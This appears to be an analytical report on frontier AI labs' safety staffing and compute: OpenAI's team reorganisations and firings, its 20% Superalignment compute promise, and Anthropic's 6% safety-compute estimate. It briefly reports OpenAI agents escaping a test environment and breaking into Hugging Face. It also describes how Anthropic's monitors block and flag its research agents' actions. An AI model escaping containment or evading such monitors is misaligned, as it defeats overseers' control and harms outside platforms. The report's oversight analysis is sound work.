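Kokotajlo's figure also seems to track a particular group of people, so it would not include newly hired researchers. After OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, some of its researchers moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects, he said. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", but did not give its own count.

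Some researchers would not consider the loss serious. Goldman notes that the prominent AI figures Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought concern about AI threatening humanity was overblown. On their view, a lab that moved people from AGI safety to the safety of current products might be using them better. But Goldman reports that some of the most effective ways of controlling current models came from AGI safety researchers, so the two kinds of work are not easy to separate.

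In October 2024 OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, also left because he wanted more freedom to publish. He said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready. According to Fortune (2024), the team's economic research went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and Brundage did not specify where the other staff were going. Economic research under a chief economist may have a different purpose from research on whether the company is ready for its own technology.

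Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved its six or seven members to other teams. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation. Joshua Achiam, the team's leader, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July. Mission Alignment mostly helped employees and the public understand OpenAI's mission, while Superalignment did technical research on controlling AI far more capable than people. Gizmodo therefore overstates their similarity when it describes Mission Alignment as apparently the successor to Superalignment. Disbanding Mission Alignment removed a group whose job was to remind the company of its purpose, but it ended little technical safety research.

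### The disputed end of the Preparedness team

OpenAI made larger changes in July 2026, when it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. In a memo to staff reported by WIRED, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles had become shorter.

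The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI created the team in 2023 to judge whether its models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The news looked especially bad because OpenAI's agents had just escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

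OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that this is nearly the same arrangement the Financial Times had described, in which senior staff in existing teams now handled each subject. OpenAI and the newspaper disagree about whether the result is still a team.

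Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job, although Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* refers to "staff cuts". The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at OpenAI to work on AI that can improve itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. OpenAI therefore divided the Preparedness staff by subject but kept their work within the safety organisation instead of handing it to product teams. The change could have little practical effect if the specialists still meet and produce a joint assessment. Otherwise, a danger that combines several subjects, such as a model that can both break into computers and help with biology, could get less attention.

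Several senior people also left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been in the job for less than a year. Four departures hardly affect headcount, but these removed people senior enough to argue with other executives.

Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's first head of Preparedness, moved to research on AI reasoning in 2024 and left the company in May 2026. He returned in October to work on safety with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). Madry said AI had entered a different phase since he left and that safety now had to be a central priority.

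### Anthropic moves product engineers

Anthropic made a much larger transfer in the other direction. In an August 31, 2026 post, it said it had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. That is more than the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had found there in March, but no more than 3% of a workforce of at least 5,000.

Anthropic's transfer of 150 engineers to security, privacy and reliability work is better evidence of changed priorities than a statement that safety matters, because the company gave up product work to make it. But it doesn't mean that Anthropic more than doubled its safety staff. Security engineers may stop someone from stealing a dangerous model, which is safety work by most definitions. Many companies treat privacy as part of ethics. Reliability often means keeping a service running, which a customer would call a product improvement. A lab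 could count all 150 engineers as safety staff without adding anyone who studies whether its models deceive people.

Anthropic has lost senior safety staff too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026. In his letter, he wrote that "the world is in peril" and suggested that it was hard to make sure the organisation's values guided its actions, Scripps News reported.

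### One resignation and three dismissals at OpenAI

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with each major model, resigned from the company in early October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. In three and a half years there, he helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (its rules for handling dangerous capabilities) and oversaw reports on 12 launches, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*.

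Robinson's complaint was mainly about culture. He wrote that OpenAI moved from launch to launch without enough care and relied on fixing problems after they appeared. He wanted labs to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection. But as far as he knew, he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe, according to passages of the essay in the newsletter thezvi. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reported OpenAI's reply that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary.

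Robinson's criticism also shows a weakness of headcounts. He said on The Ezra Klein Show that nobody knows how to do alignment yet, so the problem was not a lack of resources or effort. If he is right, doubling a lab's safety staff might do little by itself to solve that problem. Hiring a few people who had run safety at an airline could do more to reduce the everyday failures he worried about, yet it would barely change the share of staff who work on safety.

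OpenAI fired three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. This case is harder to judge because the two sides disagree about the basic facts. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes Korbak and Balesni as researchers who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang as a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak was also the main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

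OpenAI told CBS News that all three researchers had handled sensitive information outside company procedures (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). It later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not say exactly what each person had done.

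The fullest account of OpenAI's firing of three researchers is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Its security staff examined their phones and found some had set their chats on the messaging app Signal to disappear. A week later, OpenAI fired all three. It said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

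Each of the three disputes the company's version. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. All three deny leaking confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the press leak that prompted the investigation.

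The public evidence doesn't settle which side is right. A company protecting valuable designs has good reason to investigate leaks, and may have legal reasons not to publish details about former employees. But two of the three had been pressing OpenAI to keep its models' written reasoning visible to people who check them, and Korbak had complained that METR might not get enough access. That history makes OpenAI's vague explanation harder to accept. The staff may also have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have treated them more harshly than it would have treated less outspoken employees.

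The three dismissals were a small cut in numbers. They would be a fifth of OpenAI's technical safety researchers by McAleese's very low estimate of 15, and a much smaller share of any broader count. The effect on the remaining staff may be greater. Korbak said that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three asked OpenAI to keep working with outside auditors and to protect open discussion. An OpenAI research leader "strongly agreed" with their recommendations, according to a staff memo described in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. On October 31, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers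 and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

### Does spreading staff help or weaken safety?

In most cases, companies that dissolved a team spread its staff across other teams and cut relatively few of them. OpenAI's AGI safety group shrank mainly because people resigned. None of the cases was simply a change of name, although OpenAI's account of Preparedness comes close to describing one. Whether spreading staff out does harm is therefore more important than whether "disbanded" was the right word.

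As with embedding safety work, the argument for spreading a team's staff across the lab is that they can raise problems early rather than just before launch. This matters more when release cycles are short, because a separate review takes up a larger part of each cycle.

After the July merger, OpenAI's safety staff evidently still had some power under a research leader. In September 2026 the company rated its Astra model "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its own rules, and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections. But this happened soon after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI was under great public pressure, so it isn't clear that the merger helped.

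The argument against spreading safety staff across product teams is that they then answer to managers with launch dates to meet. Interviews by Ali and colleagues support this, since ethics staff struggled most where launches set the priorities. Microsoft's case also supports it. Montgomery defended moving ethics work into product teams while telling staff that executives wanted new models released very fast, and those teams would have felt that pressure most directly.

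Having its own name and manager didn't reliably make a team independent either, since executives could still block its papers or fire its members. Google removed the leaders of its Ethical AI team. Microsoft's separate team failed to get the protections it wanted for artists. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained more influence over what researchers could publish about AGI risks.

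On balance, the worry that safety teams lose independence has better support, because it rests on what staff experienced at several companies. The benefits of working closely with product teams are plausible, but the evidence for them comes mostly from the companies that made the changes. Better evidence would compare the same kind of work before and after a team moved. A lab could publish how many days its safety staff had to test each model, how often they asked for a delay and how often they got one. If these numbers improved after the staff joined product teams, the critics would be wrong about that lab.

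A lab could also seek both benefits by having safety staff work alongside product teams every day while someone without a launch deadline decides their pay and promotion. OpenAI's structure doesn't fully do this, because Glaese is responsible for research as well as safety. The Hugging Face investigation showed how those duties can conflict. According to OpenAI, she wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property, while Korbak wanted METR to have more access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since let staff from four outside organisations work as "embedded assessors", but that one of them, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without prior approval.

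## Did OpenAI keep its promise of 20% of its compute?

OpenAI probably didn't keep its promise as most people understood it. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the compute it then had to work on controlling AI far smarter than people. The Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up to lead that work, apparently received far less than that before the company dissolved it ten months later. But the promise was worded so loosely that OpenAI could still technically keep it without giving up much.

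### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), posted on July 5 by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The two led the new Superalignment team. *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), from AIwire, reports that most of Leike's existing alignment team joined it.

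Sutskever and Leike wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. OpenAI's main way of making models behave well relied on people judging their answers. That would stop working once the models became too capable for people to tell good answers from bad ones.

Their four-year plan was to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use "vast amounts of compute" to have it work on the rest of the problem. They would first need a way to train it, probably with other AI models helping people judge its work. Next they would search its behaviour and internal calculations for problems. Finally, they would deliberately train some models to be misaligned and see whether their tests caught them.

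The post contains two versions of the promise. Near the top, OpenAI says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it commits "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment. Sutskever and Leike called the new team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but said they expected many teams to contribute. So OpenAI promised the compute for work on superintelligence alignment, but did not explicitly say that the Superalignment team would get all of it. It also didn't give the number of chips.

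### The refusals and the end of the team

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, gives the fullest account of what happened next. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers who needed more between reviews could request "flex" compute from outside the budget. About six unnamed people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that the team's regular budget never came close to 20% and that executives routinely refused its flex requests.

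These people said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions.

In December 2023 the team did publish experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, a small version of the problem people would face in controlling a superintelligence. But one source said the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

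By then the team had also lost its most powerful advocate. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team then found it harder to get chips, because nobody else on it had enough influence to secure them. Another said the shortage had existed from the beginning, which would mean that OpenAI's leaders were already failing to provide the chips while Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, ran the team.

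Sutskever announced on May 14, 2024, that he was leaving, and Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company. Fortune (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the team would become part of OpenAI's broader research efforts.

Leike explained his resignation on X on May 17, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever did not complain and said he was confident that OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence "that is both safe and beneficial", according to Fortune (2024).

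### How good is the evidence?

The promise, the resignations and the end of the team are all well documented. Leike, who co-led the team and knew what chips it had, said on the record that it was "sometimes" short of compute over the previous few months, but he gave no figure. The stronger claims, that executives repeatedly refused the team's requests and that it never got close to 20%, come only from Kahn's unnamed sources.

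They stayed anonymous because some feared for their jobs and others feared losing their shares in OpenAI. The company made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said that he hadn't known about this clause, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was fixing its paperwork. Because of agreements like these, a friendly farewell is weak evidence that someone left happy.

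Kahn's six sources are fairly convincing, although every research team may want more chips and people in or close to a team of about 25 might simply share a grievance. They agreed about the shortfall but disagreed about when it began, which is less likely if they were repeating an agreed story. OpenAI could also have answered them with a single number. Quartz also asked the company for comment and got no immediate reply, but its article mostly retells Kahn's and shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

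However, these statements alone don't show that OpenAI fell short on every reading of its promise. Kahn's sources said the team never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. That would be true if the team got 5%, and the promise could have meant 5% a year for four years.

According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. Growth in OpenAI's total compute wouldn't explain a figure that low. If the total grew at a steady rate during 2024, 5% of what the company had at the start of the year would still have been about 3% of the total in May. But The New Yorker may have relied on some of the same people as Kahn, and the figure is less useful without a date or a clear total.

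Sworn testimony has added little evidence on whether OpenAI kept its promise. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Under cross-examination, she agreed that commercial AI products needed computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

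Her account fits Leike's complaint about priorities, but she worked on a different team, and the reported testimony doesn't include a figure for Superalignment's chips. She also recalled hearing at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband Superalignment, but Fortune reported the disbanding in May 2024, the week it happened, so the earlier date is almost certainly right.

The outcome of Musk's lawsuit doesn't show whether OpenAI kept its promise either, because OpenAI could have won whether or not it gave the research team the promised compute. Musk claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, and the judge told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's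 Altman over Elon Musk* reported.

### What OpenAI says it promised

OpenAI gave its answer only after five US senators wrote to Altman on July 22, 2024, in a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024). They asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" and, if not, for the actual percentage.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31 that the company would keep its promise over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. The request for the actual percentage no longer applied because he had answered yes.

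Altman repeated the commitment on X the next day. He wrote that, "as we said last july", OpenAI would allocate "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduces his wording.

Altman's account differs from what OpenAI said last July. He was right that the company never reserved the whole amount for one team, but the other teams were supposed to contribute to superintelligence alignment. Sutskever and Leike had written that this work was "in addition to" OpenAI's existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and disinformation. Altman's account allows OpenAI to count all of those efforts toward the 20%.

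It could also allow OpenAI to count a good deal of ordinary model development toward the 20%. When Leike left, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that they wanted "harmony of safety and capabilities" and an approach based on testing the models that the company was building. This may be a sensible way to run a lab, but it produces a lot of work that serves both purposes, and OpenAI has not said how much of that work counts toward the 20%. Tech Brew reports that Altman later told The New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", and counting the safety-adjacent ones would make 20% much easier to reach.

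Dissolving the team also made the promise harder to check, because it ended the one budget that anyone could easily have compared with the promised amount. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was more hopeful about moving the researchers into OpenAI's main research arm, but conceded that critics had good reason to be sceptical.

Altman's version differs from the original in another way, because he left out "secured to date". Taken literally, he promised a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, however much it grew. Many others shortened the promise in the same way. Leike himself posted in 2023 that "20% of compute is not a small amount", and the senators and Quartz also wrote as if the promise covered all of OpenAI's computing power. (OpenAI's newer 20% figure, from 2026, is unrelated. It is the extra compute needed to monitor models while they run, as Xataka's *Qué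 significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains.)

### How much compute was it?

The missing words, "secured to date," matter because they limit the promise to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company has grown very quickly since then.

OpenAI did not publish its total compute for July 2023. The nearest estimate is Epoch AI's for the end of that year, about 103,000 H100-equivalents. If the July total was the same, 20% would have been about 20,600 H100-equivalents. That is more than Meta used to train its largest model of 2024, and it would have given each of Superalignment's 25 or so remaining members more than 800.

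But OpenAI promised the compute "over the next four years", and nobody explained how to divide it among those years. One of Kahn's sources said the team never found out whether the promise meant "20% each year for four years" or "5% a year for ...". It could even have meant 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth.

If the team was to have 20% each year, it would have had about 20,600 H100-equivalents running for all four years, worth about $1.4 billion at the 2024 rental price of roughly $2 an hour per H100. At 5% a year, it would have had about 5,150, worth about $360 million.

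OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A fixed amount equal to 20% of the 2023 total is therefore about 1.2% of the 2025 total (20% ÷ 17), and a quarter of that amount is about 0.3%. The table applies each reading of the promise to the 2025 total.

| Reading of the promise | H100-equivalents owed at the end of 2025 | Share of OpenAI's compute at that date |
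|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 349,000 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 total in each year | 20,600 | 1.2% |
| 5% of the 2023 total in each year | 5,150 | 0.3% |
| 1% of the 2023 total in each of the first three years, then 17% | 1,030 | 0.06% |

The largest of the four amounts in the table is more than 300 times the smallest, and people could reasonably have called any of them "OpenAI's 20% promise".

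The starting point is also uncertain. OpenAI probably had fewer chips in July 2023 than in December, which would make the fixed amounts smaller. But "secured" could easily include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, since the South China Morning Post described the promise as a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". Epoch's estimate of growth is rough too. The 1.2% would be 1.5% if compute grew 13-fold and 0.9% if it grew 23-fold.

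Even with these corrections, growth made the promise very easy to keep. OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025 could deliver four years of compute at the 20% rate in about 17 days, or at the 5% rate in a little over four days. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could have given alignment no compute until 2026 and still have had time to provide the full amount.

According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI refused the team's requests for compute. There could be an innocent reason to leave most of the compute until late. Sutskever and Leike planned to build an automated researcher first and use vast amounts of compute afterwards, so they may have expected to need most of their chips in the final year. But OpenAI would presumably have told the team about such a schedule instead of just refusing its requests, and the team no longer existed when the later years came.

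Even if OpenAI gave alignment a constant 20,600 H100-equivalents, the researchers' compute would shrink relative to that used by the models they were supposed to make safe, because newer models usually take much more to train and run.

### What would make such a promise checkable?

OpenAI could have avoided most of these disputes by adding a few sentences to its promise. Nobody can check a promise of compute unless it includes six details.

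| Detail | What OpenAI wrote in July 2023 | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Compute "we've secured", with no amount | A total in H100-equivalents, and whether it includes chips on order |
| Date | "To date" | The day of the count, or a rule for updating it |
| Period | "Over the next four years" | A minimum for each quarter |
| Control | Nothing | The name of the team or person who decides how to use the chips |
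| Work that counts | Superintelligence alignment, with contributions from many teams | A list of eligible work and a rule for dual-purpose work |
| Reporting | Nothing | Who publishes the results, and when |

A quarterly minimum would have been especially useful to Superalignment because the team could have pointed to a shortfall within months. It would have required little extra work, since OpenAI already reviewed its compute every quarter.

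A safety team needs control over its computing budget because the budget is of little use if the team has to ask permission each time it draws on it. The executives who decided on Superalignment's requests also had to find chips for other research and for products. If a lab reserves chips for a safety team, some may sit idle between experiments, which is wasteful when chips are scarce. The lab could lend them to other teams as long as the safety team can take them back quickly. It should then report both the chip hours the team was entitled to and the hours it used, so that outsiders can tell whether the team lacked chips or didn't need them.

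A promise of a fixed number of chips is easy to check, but those chips become a smaller share of the company's compute as it grows. A percentage of current compute keeps up with growth, but outsiders can check it only if they also know the company's total, which labs prefer to keep secret. A lab could promise a fixed number and raise it every year.

Whoever reports the figures should also be free to publish unfavorable ones. Superalignment's staff knew roughly how much compute they were getting, but those who spoke to Kahn feared what they would lose by saying so publicly.

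OpenAI could have promised that from July 2023 to June 2027, the Superalignment team would control at least 20,000 H100-equivalents, to be used only for research on aligning superintelligence. It could also have promised that within 30 days of the end of each quarter, the team's leaders would publish how many chip-hours the team had received and used. The public would then have known by the end of October 2023 whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

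## How much compute goes to safety work now?

Anthropic gave the clearest figure, estimating that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026. If research took half of Anthropic's compute, safety took around 3% of the total. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new monitoring needs extra compute equal to 20% of what the monitored work uses, which is different from safety's share of OpenAI's total compute.

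### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic published its estimate on September 17, 2026, five days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. In the same post, it reported how much of its AI research Claude does and how closely the company oversees its AI agents. Anthropic included compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", according to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Total compute is easier to verify than the share used for safety, because data centres are hard to hide but the same chips can run both safety and capability experiments.

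The 6% is a share of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20, so it excludes compute used to serve customers. Infobae reported that the safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluations.

To calculate the share of its compute that goes to safety, a lab has to decide which computing jobs count as safety work. Neither Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* nor Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains how Anthropic sorted its jobs. Mint's article does explain that Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records, but it did so to measure Claude's part in its research.

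Estimates of how much compute goes to safety could vary a lot with how jobs are sorted. The easiest method is to count everything the safety team runs as safety work. But a safety researcher may spend a week helping to fix the next model's training, and a capability researcher may test whether that model refuses to help with a cyberattack. Sorting job by job would classify both correctly, but someone has to look at each job. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that labs log the owner, chip type, time, code and data of every research job, then have AI models and people classify the jobs from those records.

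Anthropic counts compute as capability when it serves safety and capability equally, so it presumably counts a job that mainly serves safety as safety, even if the job also makes the model a little more capable. Dean and Larsen would be stricter, since they count a job with any capability benefit as capability.

Suppose that a lab's research uses 1,000 chip-hours. Of these, 40 serve only safety, 20 serve mainly safety, 50 serve both equally, and the other 890 serve mainly or only capability. These invented numbers give very different safety shares under different rules:

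| What counts as safety | Chip-hours | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Only work with no capability benefit (Dean and Larsen's rule) | 40 | 4% |
| Work that serves safety more than capability (Anthropic's rule, as it seems to work) | 60 | 6% |
| The same, plus half of the work that serves both equally | 85 | 8.5% |
| The same, plus all of the work that serves both equally | 110 | 11% |

Anthropic's rule for ties lowers the share, but other mistakes could still raise it. For example, an evaluation of how well a model can break into computers is safety work, but capability researchers can also use it to check whether their last change made the model a better programmer. If Anthropic counts every such evaluation as mainly safety, 6% could be too high by a stricter standard.

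No rule will settle all of these cases. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write a definition that governments or labs could use to limit capability research. They concluded that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification, and that it is better to misclassify safety work as capability work than the reverse. They also noted that how one classifies a job hardly matters if it uses very little compute. Such jobs also have little effect on Anthropic's share, because it counts chip-hours and not projects. In the example above, misclassifying one job of 20 chip-hours would move the share from 6% to 4% or 8%, while misclassifying dozens of tiny jobs might not change it visibly.

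A single week is also a small sample. Suppose the same lab moves chips from serving customers to a large training run, adding 500 chip-hours to its research. Its safety researchers still use 60 chip-hours, but their share drops from 6% to 4%. If the lab is instead about to release a model and runs an extra 40 chip-hours of safety tests, the share rises to almost 10%. Anthropic calls its figures a snapshot, and neither Mint nor Business Today gives a reason for the choice of week. A reader would need to know whether Anthropic was in the middle of a big training run or about to release a model that week. An average over several months would be much better.

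According to Business Today, Anthropic also acknowledged that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute, and that labs have no standard method for such measurements.

### What the 12% refers to

Anthropic gave a second figure, about 12%, which news outlets interpreted in three different ways. Most took it to mean that about 12% of the compute used for AI-led research went to safety projects.

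In her Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary gave the two figures as a range, writing that "between 6 to 12%" of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gave a third version, in which AI-led research made up 12% of all Anthropic's research compute. In that case, the 12% would not measure safety work.

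The table shows what each version would mean for a lab that uses a million chip-hours a week for research, 60,000 of them for safety.

| Reading of the 12% | What the lab did |
|---|---|
| Safety share of AI-led research | If AI-led research used 300,000 chip-hours, 36,000 of them went to safety |
| Upper end of a range | Safety received up to 120,000 chip-hours |
| AI-led research's share of all research | AI-led research used 120,000 chip-hours, and an unknown number of them went to safety |

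The first reading is almost certainly right. Soni, Mint, Business Today, Infobae and the Israeli business newspaper Globes, in *אנתרופיק מציגה*, all give it. Infobae and Globes are the clearest, since both describe safety as a share of AI-led research. Only EconoTimes gives a different version, published more than five weeks after the others.

The Bloomberg version is close to the first reading, but it could mislead readers in three ways. The 6% is an average over all research, including the AI-led part, so it can't be the bottom of a range. If safety got 12% of the AI-led part, it must have got less than 6% of the rest. Readers could also take "computing resources" to include the chips that serve customers, which would imply a much larger amount for safety. Finally, monitoring is only one kind of safety work. Anthropic monitors its research agents, but it lists alignment, interpretability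 and evaluations as the work behind the 6%.

AI-led research can't have used more than about half of Anthropic's research compute that week, because safety work got 12% of the compute used for AI-led research but only 6% of all research compute. (Both figures are rounded, so the limit could be as high as 57%.) Safety's share of the remaining research compute would be 4% if AI-led research used a quarter of the total, and 2% if it used 40%.

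Anthropic's best-known statistic, that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, is not a substitute for the missing number. It is from August and measures a share of work, not of chip-hours. Anthropic's definition of "lead" requires that Claude be able to complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It isn't clear that the "AI-driven" research in the compute figures meets the same standard.

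The reason safety takes twice as large a share of AI-led research is unclear. The most likely explanation is that people still lead most of the jobs that use the most chips, such as training a large model. Agents may do more of the small experiments with clear goals, which are common in safety research.

The project that nine Claude agents carried out in April 2026 fits this explanation. The agents used about $18,000 of compute to test whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that they worked for 800 hours in total, at about $22.50 of compute per hour, and designed every experiment themselves. People only chose the problem and decided how to score the results. However, the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. A cheap result may therefore still need an expensive test before it makes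 any real model safer, and a lab that doesn't fund such tests won't find out whether its methods work.

### From research compute to all compute

Most people who ask how much of a lab's compute goes to safety probably mean a share of all its compute. Anthropic's figure, 6%, is a share of research compute only, so converting it means multiplying by the fraction of all compute that goes to research. Assuming that fraction is half, 6% of research compute is 3% of the total (0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03).

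Half is a reasonable guess for the share of Anthropic's compute that goes to research and training, but the share could easily be higher or lower. Epoch AI thinks it was a majority in 2025, but Anthropic's sales have grown enormously since then, and serving customers also takes chips. Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with an invented lab that spends 68% of its compute on research. The table applies Anthropic's 6% to several possible shares.

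| Research share of all compute | Safety research as a share of all compute |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8% |
| 50% (assumed above) | 3% |
| 68% (Dean and Larsen's invented lab) | 4.1% |
| 75% (roughly OpenAI's share of spending in 2024) | 4.5% |

So the answer is between about 2% and 5% for any plausible split. Different rules for classifying dual-purpose work can produce a wider range, so knowing how Anthropic sorted its jobs would help more than knowing exactly how much compute its customers use.

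The conversion covers only safety research. A lab also uses compute to protect its products, for example by running classifiers, small models that check customers' conversations for misuse. These run alongside the model that serves the customer, so a lab would not normally count them as research. Dean and Larsen count them separately in their invented lab, which uses 4% of its compute for research that does not improve capabilities and another 4% for these classifiers. If Anthropic's classifiers also used 4% of its compute, its safety share of all compute would be 7% instead of 3%. The 4% was not measured at a real lab, so it only illustrates how much the conversion could leave out.

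The 6% may also leave out Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents. One monitor screens their actions in advance, and it blocked about 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed in August. A second monitor reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags one or two transcripts per thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week, for another automated check. About 50 cases a week reach a person. At that flag rate, the second monitor reads 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, which must take considerable compute. If the 6% leaves this out, Anthropic's total safety effort is larger than that figure suggests.

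A small percentage can still be a lot of compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, written for Epoch AI. If the money was divided in the same way as the chips, 3% would be about $300 million for the quarter, or $23 million a week, enough to pay for well over a thousand projects like the $18,000 one. That is about $1.2 billion a year, nearly three times the $433 million Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2023.

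Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold each year, so the company could let the safety share fall from 6% to 3% in a year and still spend twice as much on safety. That would be progress if safety research needs a certain number of experiments, but it might not be if the research has to keep up with ever more capable models.

### OpenAI's 20% for monitoring

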